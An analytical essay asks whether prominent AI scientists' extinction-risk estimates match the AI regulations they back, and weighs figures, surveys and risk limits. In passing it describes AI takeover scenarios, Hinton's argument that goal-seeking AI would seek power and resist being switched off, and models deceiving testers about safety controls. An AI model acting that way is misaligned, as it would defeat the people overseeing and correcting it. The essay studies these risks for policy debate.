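# Do AI scientists' policy demands match the extinction risks they state?

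## What do an extinction probability and a policy demand each say?

An extinction probability, or p(doom), is the chance a person gives that AI will kill all humans, though AI researchers also use the term loosely for almost any AI catastrophe. Some of the scientists who laid the foundations of the field now publicly give such a figure, often ten or twenty percent. They also sign letters and endorse bills. The rules they have supported range from requiring companies to publish their safety plans to banning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at almost all mental tasks. The subject reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and many readers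 learned from it that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction.

Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within three decades. Common Dreams reported in *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations* that his earlier figure was 10%. In July 2025 he endorsed a California bill, SB 53. In a statement published by Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, he called greater transparency requirements "an important step towards addressing those risks."

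Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Governor Newsom's office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). The law requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with trade secrets blacked out, and to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It also protects employees who reveal violations. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties from a company that breaks these rules, but the law creates no new liability for harm done by an AI system, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Senator Wiener. The law gives nobody the power to stop a model, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called its approach "very light-touch".

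A man who thinks there is at least a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies has praised a publishing requirement. These two facts alone don't show that he disbelieves his own number or has badly misjudged the remedy, though either might be true of some people in this debate. Both the number and the endorsement leave out a good deal.

### The parts of a probability statement

A probability of disaster means little unless we know which event it refers to, what time span it covers, and whether the speaker has already accounted for what society will do to prevent the disaster.

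Hinton has given similar probabilities for extinction, AI takeover and catastrophe, which are different outcomes. In April 2025 he again gave 10% to 20%, but this time for AI systems that "take over", and he called the figure a "wild guess", as Nolan (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. AI systems could take over without killing anyone. At another event he put the chance of catastrophic outcomes at 20% within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, and a catastrophe can be much less severe than extinction or takeover. He may well think these outcomes are about equally likely, or he may not be distinguishing them when he talks to journalists, and the figures don't show which.

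The time span matters because a 10% risk over ten years leaves far less time for study and treaty-making than the same risk over a century. In September 2026, Hinton called 10% a not unreasonable estimate for extinction and said that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps ten or less, as 凤凰网科技 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). Because his estimate hardly changed as the time span shortened, the implied risk per year rose several times over.

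People most often leave out the condition. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI systems to their intended goals, backed Coxon's warning with an unusually full statement. He said AI could "kill all humans", and Briefly's *Shut It Down* quotes his odds as "greater than 10% within the next decade". But he did not say whether those odds assume that governments do nothing or allow for everything that governments and companies will probably do. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, did state a condition, though of a different kind. If people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he wrote, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". He gave no overall probability. To work one out, a reader would need his odds that anyone builds superintelligence without that alignment,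 and his odds that losing control of it would be deadly.

Some made-up numbers show how far the condition can move a figure. Suppose Anna believes that AI will kill everyone with a probability of 50% if society's response is inadequate. She also thinks an adequate response would remove the danger altogether, and she gives an 80% chance that society will manage one. Her overall probability is then

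0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 50% = 10%.

Suppose Anna thinks the risk of extinction from AI is 50% if nobody acts in time, but 10% overall, because she expects that people probably will act. A legislator who hears only the 10% figure and takes it for the risk of doing nothing understates her estimate of that risk by a factor of five. If enough legislators relax because 10% sounds low, they undermine the response she was expecting when she gave that figure.

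Differences in event and time span can produce the same gap even without a difference in condition. Say Ben gives a 50% chance that AI permanently takes control from humans this century. He thinks 40% of such takeovers would kill everyone, and that half of those deadly takeovers would come within the next ten years. His chance of extinction within ten years is 50% × 40% × 50%, again 10%. Quoting his 50% beside Anna's 10% makes Ben look five times as worried as she is, though they may agree exactly on the chance of extinction in the near future.

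The condition "if nobody acts" is ambiguous. Companies do some safety work just to sell a product that works properly, and it is unclear whether a scenario in which nobody acts still includes that work. Two people who both say 50% may therefore be imagining quite different scenarios.

For policy, the useful quantity is how much a rule changes the risk. Imagine that Anna thinks a disclosure law would raise the chance of an adequate response from 80% to 84%, because the public and lawmakers would see trouble sooner. Her overall probability of extinction would then fall from 10% to 8%. She thinks the law would remove a fifth of the danger without stopping any model. The 8% that remains after the rule is applied is called the residual risk. Anna can fully support the law and still find the residual risk appalling.

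### Five steps of strictness

Demands on AI companies also need sorting, because "regulation" can mean almost anything. The table arranges them in five steps, which differ mainly in who can stop a model and when. Most concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

| Step | What a company must do | Who can stop a model | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency rule | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Only the company itself | Whenever the company chooses |
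| Mandatory testing, audits and liability | Test for dangerous abilities, take set precautions, admit outside auditors, pay for harm | The company, which may have a duty to hold a model back; a court or regulator, if the law lets it enforce that duty | After a failed test, a breach or an accident |
| Licensing | Show an authority that the model is safe enough | The authority, by withholding approval | Before training or before release |
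| Conditional pause or pacing | Halt at a stated danger sign or a missed safety requirement; under pacing, keep to an agreed slower speed | A regulator, or a body that several governments set up | When the trigger occurs; under pacing, throughout |
| Prohibition | Refrain from building the banned class of system | Governments that enforce the ban | From the start, until stated conditions are met |

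SB 53 is on the lowest step, but transparency rules differ. California makes companies publish their plans, while the European Union's AI Act has them disclose more detailed plans privately to a government agency. California also requires a company to tell the state if one of its models deceives testers about how well its safety controls work and the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. That requirement bears directly on the fear of losing control of AI, but the company still decides what to do next.

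Mandatory testing turns some of companies' promises into legal duties. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required rigorous safety testing for dangerous capabilities, as TIME reported in August 2024. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state senate passed in 2025 also went beyond disclosure, barring companies from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). Under such a rule, the company first judges its own model, and the authorities mostly act afterwards. Expecting to pay damages gives a company reason to prevent accidents, but no court could award damages after an extinction, so liability can reduce that risk only to the extent that precautions against smaller disasters also prevent extinction.

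Licensing puts the burden of proof on developers. In an October 2026 interview, Hinton argued that companies should have to show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it, much as drug makers must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, describes this as a change from releasing first and observing later to proving safety first, with independent evaluation of the evidence. But a licence to release a model, unlike a licence to train one, would come too late to prevent it from escaping control inside the laboratory building it.

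A licence refusal stops one model, whereas a conditional pause can stop a whole class of work at every company it covers. How strict a pause is depends almost entirely on its trigger. It may begin next year if the threshold is low and an independent body judges whether it has been met, or never if the threshold is high and the companies do the measuring themselves. Pacing, the 2026 term for deliberately slowing AI development across all leading companies and countries, doesn't depend on a danger sign. Prohibition is the strictest demand, and US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

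The table ranks rules roughly by how much power they create to stop AI, and the burden on a particular company can follow a different order. A ban on superintelligence would not affect any chatbot now on sale, so a company with no plans to build superintelligence might find it less burdensome than licensing. Licensing can range from little more than a transparency rule, if the authority approves every application, to a prohibition, if it approves none. Real bills also combine steps.

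### Near-term demand and preferred policy

In August 2024 Hinton signed a letter supporting SB 1047 with Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it contained no licensing regime. Newsom vetoed the bill. Hinton, Bengio and Russell then publicly supported SB 53, which the Assembly's analysis described as much narrower than SB 1047. Russell remarked that the law placed fewer requirements on AI companies than on sandwich shops.

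Between the two bills, Hinton raised his extinction estimate from 10% to a range of 10% to 20%, yet the second bill he endorsed was weaker than the first. These are consistent because an endorsement doesn't measure how much regulation a scientist thinks the danger calls for. Legislators draft the bills, and a scientist can support one, oppose it or keep quiet. Supporting a bill means thinking it is better than nothing, or better than whatever would replace it.

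A scientist's near-term demand is what they ask a legislature or government to adopt now. Their preferred policy is what they say the world should do if governments could agree on it and enforce it. Many apparent contradictions come from comparing a scientist's risk estimate with the near-term demand alone. Hinton's endorsement of SB 53 looks much less odd beside his other requests. He has said that AI companies should spend "like a third" of their computing power on safety research, as CBS News reported in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, and he has repeatedly called for stronger regulation across the world. By October 2026 his near-term demand had moved up two steps, to approval before release.

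The distinction can also be too convenient, because anyone can prefer a severe policy without doing anything to bring it about, and a critic may fairly ask what a person has done. A preferred policy should therefore count only if the person has stated it publicly and in enough detail to place it on one of the five steps, which "strict regulation" is too vague to allow. Dates also matter, because a mismatch between a 2026 estimate and a 2024 endorsement may show only that someone changed their mind in between.

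### Three tests of proportionality

A policy demand is proportionate if its strictness fits the size of the risk its author states. "Fits" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about Hinton or Bengio often mean different ones.

On the tolerable-risk test, a demand is proportionate if the rule would bring the risk down to a level that society could accept. People usually think about aircraft and nuclear reactors this way. Only the residual risk counts, so a law that cuts the probability of extinction from 10% to 8% fails, however small its burden. A near-term demand will nearly always fail if its own supporters call it a first step, so it is fairer to apply the test to their preferred policy.

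A rule passes the cost-benefit test if its benefit is in line with its cost. The size of the risk reduction matters here, but even a very small one can be enough. If a disclosure law lowered the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9%, it would save an expected eight million of the roughly eight billion people alive, and would require only some paperwork from a handful of rich companies. Such a law easily passes this test but fails the tolerable-risk test by a wide margin. Much of the disagreement over modest demands comes from this difference. Defenders say the law is well worth having, critics reply that it leaves nearly all the danger in place, and both can be right. But if a stricter rule would save far more lives at a reasonable cost, and legislators would accept it, the cost-benefit test makes it hard to justify asking only for the modest one.

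The ranking test checks whether people with higher estimates ask for stricter policies. It is the easiest test to apply to a public record because it doesn't require agreement on how much risk is tolerable or how much harm a pause would do. It can't show that anyone's demand is strict enough, since a group's demands could rise with its members' estimates and still all be too weak. It is also easy to misapply, because the estimates must be of the same event, over the same period and under the same condition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly". Hubinger's figure is "greater than 10%", but it is for the death of every human within a decade, so the two numbers don't show which man should ask for the stricter rule.

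## What probabilities have prominent AI scientists given?

Most of the famous estimates come from interviews, and in some the scientist agreed to a number the interviewer proposed. For each estimate, the table gives the event and time span the scientist had in mind, how he assumed society would respond to the danger, and the reasons he gave.

| Person and date | Figure | Event | Time span | Assumed response by society | Grounds offered |
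| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | Over 50% | "The existential threat" | Not stated | Not stated | His own view, before allowing for colleagues' views |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years | Not stated | Humans have never dealt with anything more intelligent than themselves |
| Hinton, April 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over | Not stated | Not stated | "Wild guess" |
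| Hinton, July 2025 | About 20% | AI "devours all of us" | 20 years | Not stated | "Gut feelings" |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% is not unreasonable | Human extinction | Perhaps ten years or less | Not stated | Nobody knows how to estimate it |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Not stated | Not stated with the figure | A chain of separate steps |
| Stuart Russell, December 2025 | None of his own | Human extinction | – | – | Cites other people's figures |
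| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Ten years from the building of powerful AI | People try to prevent it | "Best guesses" |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | Ten years from the building of powerful AI | People try to prevent it | "Best guesses" |
| Jan Leike, 2023 | 10–90% | p(doom), undefined | Not stated | Not stated | Agreed to a range the interviewer read out |
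| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Not stated | Adds that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
| Dario Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | Not stated | Not stated | Adds failures of AI to misuse by people and states |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | None |
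| Yann LeCun, reported in 2026 | No percentage; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Doom | Not stated | Not stated | Today's AI cannot plan and has no model of the world |

Only Christiano attached to his number an assumption about society's response.

### Hinton's private figure

In 2024 Hinton said on video that he thinks the existential risk is "more than 50 percent". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, quotes only that remark. But Hinton then said he doesn't give this number, because other people think the risk is lower. He said a plausible figure that takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows is "sort of 10 to 20%". The range that newspapers report as Hinton's belief is therefore a compromise between his own judgement and his colleagues'.

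He described no formula, but a weighted average shows how far he must have moved. Suppose his own figure is 50% and his colleagues average 5%, the typical answer in the 2023 survey described below. If he gives his own view a weight *w*, his public figure is

50% × *w* + 5% × (1 − *w*).

He has to give his own estimate a weight of one ninth to arrive at 10%, or one third to arrive at 20%. On these assumptions, he gives his colleagues' estimates together at least twice as much weight as his own.

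Averaging in his colleagues' views is a reasonable way for Hinton to handle disagreement. They are experts too, they have seen much the same evidence, and he has no special reason to think that he is the one who read it correctly. The method works less well if the colleagues haven't thought hard about the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many of the AI experts it surveyed, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Averaging can also count opinions twice. If Hinton reports an average of 15% and a colleague adjusts her own estimate because of it, she is partly deferring to people whose views she has already considered.

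The 2024 remark shows that he held both estimates at once, one as his own impression and the other as his considered public estimate. JLW Newsletter's *What Are the Odds?* (2026) mistakenly presents the 10% to 20% as a downward revision of an earlier 50%.

His public estimate has stayed in the same range for about two years, though he has worded it differently. According to the newsletter *AI vs hoomans🍌* (2024), when a BBC radio presenter asked him in December 2024 whether he had changed his one-in-ten estimate, he answered "Not really, 10% to 20%", and when the guest editor remarked that he was going up, he said "If anything". Nolan reported that in April 2025 he told CBS the chance of a takeover was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, and that nearly all experts could agree on that. His own guess within those limits was 10% to 20%.

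In July 2025 Hinton meant a 20% chance that AI would wipe out everyone, although the figure is usually described as a 20% chance of "catastrophe". In the transcript published by Digital Watch, the interviewer asked how AI would devour everyone in the room, "or 20% of us?", and the exchange settled on a 20% chance that it devours all of us. A 20% chance over 20 years is close to the 10% over about ten years that he called not unreasonable in September 2026, since both come to roughly 1% a year if the danger is constant. In the September interview he also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026).

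Hinton has never claimed to have a method for estimating the probability. He told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

### Bengio, Russell and Christiano

Bengio reached his 20% estimate through a chain of reasoning in a 2023 interview. Manifold's *P(Doom)*, a page on a prediction-market site, quotes part of the interview, in which he put humanity's chance of holding off AI attacks at "maybe 50 per cent". If that was the last step, the earlier steps had a combined probability of about 40%, because 40% × 50% = 20%.

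Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, lays out a chain of this sort and asks readers to supply their own numbers. Step A is that a sufficiently dangerous AI becomes possible. B is that someone deliberately instructs it to do something catastrophic, and C that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself. D is that existing defences protect us anyway. The chance of catastrophe is then

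P(A) × P(B or C, given A) × (1 − P(D)),

where P(D) is the chance that the defences hold once the attack has come. Bengio assumes in B, C and D that society makes no relevant change to its rules. If his 20% rests on the same assumption, it is the risk of carrying on without new regulation, and his estimate for a well-regulated world would be lower. He didn't say so in the interview, so this remains a guess.

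Bengio's later statements put more weight on how bad the outcome would be. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, gives no probability and argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. In October 2025 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that even a 1% chance of extinction, or of a lesser catastrophe such as the destruction of democracies, is "not acceptable" (reported in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). In 2023 he had said that 0.1% would be enough to make him devote the rest of his life to prevention. These figures are thresholds for how much risk he would tolerate, though journalists could easily present them as estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

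Russell gave no extinction probability of his own when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, though he is often listed among the scientists who give ten or twenty percent. A lawyer asked him whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on extinction risk. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he replied that he couldn't say where the widely quoted estimates come from. He gave the example of the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25%, which he took to be a best guess. He argued that all the quoted figures are far above the risk people would accept, which he put at about one in 100 million per year.

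Russell comes closer to giving a probability in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), where he sets the acceptable risk at between one in 100 million and one in a billion and says AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". If both acceptable levels are annual, like the nuclear standard he compares them with, multiplying them by these factors gives an actual risk of between 0.01% and 1% a year. But he seems to have based this on the estimates of AI company chiefs, which he often cites, so it would be wrong to treat it as his own estimate.

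Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, gave the most carefully specified estimates of anyone here. In 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* splits this into 15 points from AI systems that humans build and 7 from smarter systems that those AIs build later. He gave a 20% chance that more than half of humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 points due to takeover and the rest to other causes. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would permanently ruin its prospects in some way in the same period, and about half of that does not involve an AI takeover.

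All these figures allow for people doing their best to prevent disaster. Christiano, the only scientist who has given both numbers, raised his 15% to about 50% when asked about a world that makes no effort to avoid takeover, though he warned that "no effort" isn't a very clear idea. He also said that readers should treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

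He has since become more alarmed and less precise. In September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. "Meaningful" could describe a probability of 2% or 40%.

### Three estimates from Anthropic, and LeCun

Leike, Hubinger and Amodei all work at Anthropic, and their figures differ mostly in what they refer to. Leike helps lead the company's alignment research. When an interviewer read him the range "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent" in 2023, he said he would probably give the same one. This shows little more than that he thinks doom is too likely to ignore but not nearly certain.

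Hubinger's statement is much more specific because it names the death of all humans and a ten-year deadline. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he said he and his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone, but gave the figure of over 10% as his own estimate. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, joined the exchange but referred more broadly to "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and gave no number. 凤凰网 wrongly attributed Hubinger's ten percent to Jacob Coxon, whose resignation had set off the exchange.

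Amodei's 25% is the figure people most often misreport. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a 2023 interview in which he gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That range combined the risk of the AI itself going wrong with the risk of people, organisations or nation states doing something terrible with it. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent might well count as such an outcome, though it would leave most people alive. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is the top of the same range applied to an even vaguer event.

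LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, regards any such number as a wild guess. In 2023 he called the alleged threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", TechSpot reported. In July 2025, an interviewer who had spoken to LeCun the day before relayed his reasons to Hinton: current AI learns mostly from text, has no model of the world and can't plan, and it would turn against people only if someone designed bad intentions into it. Hinton answered that AI was improving in all those areas, and that an AI with any goal will tend to seek power and avoid being switched off, since both help it reach the goal.

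Estimates outside this group are even higher. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put his p(doom) above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has said 99.99%.

### What surveys of researchers found

Prominent scientists may not be typical, so the views of ordinary researchers are a useful check. The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025 using answers collected two years earlier. They surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, and gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the extinction question.

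One version asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", according to Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*. The median answer for the worst outcome was 5%. A more direct version asked how likely future progress in AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 respondents. A minority who gave very large numbers raised the mean. Adding the words "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean to 14.4%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The last version asked about extinction or disempowerment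 caused by humans' inability to control AI, and its median was 10%, according to a comment on Manifold.

Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shows that the 38% comes from the question with five outcomes. The 51% must come from a version whose median was at least 10%, probably the question about control.

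The narrower question drew the higher median, even though extinction through loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more probable than extinction through AI in general. Mentioning a specific cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine, while a list with three pleasant or neutral outcomes encourages people to spread their percentages across it. Much of the gap between 38% and 51% therefore comes from wording. Answer format can have far larger effects. In a 2023 study discussed in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), people gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage, and a number about 750,000 times smaller when asked for odds in the form "1 in X" with examples to guide them.

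The survey is now old, and no survey of comparable size has replaced it. Grace's team ran another round in 2024. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, she wrote that the results "should be out soon", but they had not appeared by the spring of 2026.

The newer polls are small or draw on unusual groups. A 2025 poll of 21 people at ICLR, a major AI conference, found a median of 10%, according to Manifold. Three-quarters of the entrants in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025 gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as roughly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent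 disempowerment before 2100, but people who think the risk is tiny rarely choose that career. The results of all three polls were higher than the 5% median for the general questions of 2023, though the conference poll only equalled the 10% for that year's question about control. Researchers may have become more worried since then, but none of these polls can establish that.

### Comparing the figures

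Despite these differences, a person's figure for catastrophe sets an upper limit on the same person's figure for extinction, because extinction is one kind of catastrophe. If Amodei thinks there is a 25% chance of things going really badly, he can't consistently think extinction is more likely than that, though he might think it far less likely. Christiano's 20% for the death of most humans is likewise an upper limit on his 2023 estimate of extinction over the same period.

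The typical researcher surveyed in 2023 was less worried than Hinton. The survey question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and most versions set no deadline. Both should raise the estimates, yet the median was 5% or 10%, against Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction within 30 years.

The closest match in the table is between Hubinger and Hinton in September 2026. They give about the same probability for the same event in roughly the same decade. But their estimates aren't independent, because Hinton deliberately takes other people's opinions into account in his public figure.

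Christiano's 20% and Hubinger's "over 10%" are hard to compare because their ten-year periods start at different times. Christiano's begins when someone builds powerful AI, and Hubinger's began in September 2026. To convert one figure into the other, a reader would need to know when each man expects such AI to arrive.

The missing assumption about society's response matters most when the subject is policy. If Anyone Builds It criticizes the whole practice of quoting a p(doom) for this omission. One person may say 70% because she thinks the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because he thinks it can but won't. The second has good reason to demand strict rules, while the first might reasonably see little point in them. Her modest demands would then look hypocritical to anyone who knew only her number.

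### Which figures count against a policy demand

It is fair to compare a scientist's figure with their policy demands if they stand behind the figure, have said what event it refers to, and gave it at about the time of the demand. Hubinger's figure easily meets these conditions, and so does Hinton's 10% to 20%. Hinton calls his figure a guess, but he has repeated it for about two years and rejects 1% as silly, so he can't justify endorsing a weak bill by saying the risk is negligible.

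Hinton has explained why he doesn't use his private figure of "more than 50 percent", so critics who quote it as his estimate are holding him to a number he has set aside. Using it adds little to their case on the tolerable-risk test, because a rule that leaves too much danger when the starting risk is 10% will hardly do better at 50%. It does affect the ranking test, where it would move Hinton above most of the people in the table.

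Only the lower end of Leike's range is usable, though he never said what he meant by "doom". LeCun gives no percentage, but the ranking test requires only an order, and he clearly ranks lowest. Amodei's 25% should be compared with his demands on AI catastrophe in general. It includes deliberate misuse, so rules against AI-made weapons would partly address it, and it should not be presented as his estimate of the chance that everyone will die.

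Christiano's percentages are relevant to what he asked for in 2023. For anything he asks for now, as a member of OpenAI's board, the relevant statement is "meaningful risk", which is too vague to use in a calculation. Bengio's 20% is also dated, but he said in 2025 that a 1% chance of extinction is unacceptable, which sets his own standard for the tolerable-risk test. If his preferred policy would leave the risk above 1%, it fails that test whatever his current estimate is.

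## What response would a ten percent extinction risk justify?

At a 10% extinction risk, the tolerable-risk test and the cost-benefit test can lead to very different policies. The result of the cost-benefit test also depends on whose lives count.

### Setting a limit

Bengio has called even a 1% chance of catastrophe unacceptable. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he applied that standard to the AI companies' safety methods. He conceded that nobody can be sure those methods will fail, but that uncertainty isn't enough to satisfy him. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he wants the probability of extinction to be "infinitesimal".

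In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release OpenAI's model GPT-5. He thinks Altman must be more careful than the driver, because nobody can calculate the odds in Altman's case, eight billion lives are at stake, and Altman, unlike the driver, doesn't first ask the people he would put at risk. But Häggström admits that a powerful AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, so the taxi example shows only that a 1% risk is too high for a trivial benefit.

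Häggström doesn't insist on zero risk. He wouldn't object to a model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilization, which is probably less than the chance of setting off a global catastrophe by crossing a street. A person has to set a limit on acceptable risk somewhere above that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this limit the Faust parameter and sets his own at 2%, because he thinks other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might avert them. Häggström won't name his own figure but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

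He also calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He doesn't base his argument on that figure, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. A 10% risk amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and because 10% isn't a tiny probability, people can object to it without settling that dispute.

It matters whether the limit applies to each model or to AI as a whole. Häggström points out that if 2% is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's model too. At 2% each, extinction becomes more likely than not after 35 releases. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a forum post, generalizes this and argues for drawing the line now, because people who accept one gamble with extinction for a good enough reason will accept another, until one goes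 wrong. The post allows exceptions for AI that lowers the total risk of extinction and for gambles that prevent a fate even worse than extinction. A commenter replied that a successful superintelligence might make the world so safe that no further gambles follow. Repeated gambles also need not make extinction certain if the risks shrink quickly enough, since 2%, 1%, 0.5% and so on total less than 4%. The argument is therefore strong against giving each new model its own allowance, but much weaker against a single limit for AI as a whole.

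Russell's limit is by far the strictest that anyone here has put into numbers. In testimony quoted by PC Gamer, he said the risk from AI should be "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", no greater than the background risk from asteroids and the like. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he starts instead from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in ten million a year. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports the same limit of 1 in 100 million for AI but a meltdown figure ten times higher, so Russell's number is better read as an order of magnitude than as an exact result.

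To compare this limit with a 10% risk over ten years, the 10% has to become a yearly rate. If the risk is the same every year, the rate is

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% a year,

which is about a million times Russell's limit. At the limit, AI would kill an average of 82 people a year out of 8.2 billion. At 1.05% it would kill an average of 86 million a year, more than now die from all causes together. Even 10% over 30 years, the mildest of Hinton's extinction figures, works out at 350,000 times the limit.

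With a gap this wide, the exact probability hardly matters. Someone who thinks Hinton is wrong by a factor of a thousand, and puts the risk at 0.01% over ten years, is still a thousand times over Russell's limit. The choice of limit matters much more. A rule would have to remove four-fifths of a 10% risk to satisfy Aaronson, more than nine-tenths to satisfy Bengio, and all but about a millionth to satisfy Russell. Careful engineering might remove four-fifths of a risk, but a millionfold reduction requires something close to a proof of safety. Russell asks for one, though he admits that it is hard to say exactly what "safe" means for an AI, according to Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026).

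Supporters of a limit usually take benefits into account, though they often talk as if they didn't. In Koch's account of Russell's argument, people accept the risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards. Aaronson would accept a risk as high as 2% only because he expects AI to help against other dangers. Setting a limit partly means judging what society gets in return, so someone who expects AI to cure most diseases may reasonably set a higher limit than someone who expects better chatbots.

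### Whose consent?

Häggström considers whether AI companies need the informed consent of everyone they endanger, as a surgeon needs a patient's. He finds that the medical rule doesn't transfer well, because no large engineering project could go ahead if every person on Earth had a veto. Without that veto, however, some people will bear a risk they never agreed to. He settles for collective consent, which would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understand the subject, neither of which he saw at the time of writing.

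Russell also told Handelsblatt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental abilities, should be allowed only when there is a way to make it safe that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. Public consent could justify a looser limit on risk as well as a stricter one, since well-informed voters might accept a 2% risk for a cancer cure. But it is hard to see how a company could claim the public's agreement without asking.

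### What a cut in risk is worth

In cost-benefit analysis, the size of a risk matters mainly because it limits how much risk a rule can remove. A cheap rule that removed a 1% chance of extinction would easily be justified, but a 50% chance that no rule could change would not justify any rules.

US government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. This isn't the price of any particular person. It means roughly that people will give up $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Take a rule that cuts the extinction risk from 10% to 9%. To each American it is worth

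1% × $10 million = $100,000,

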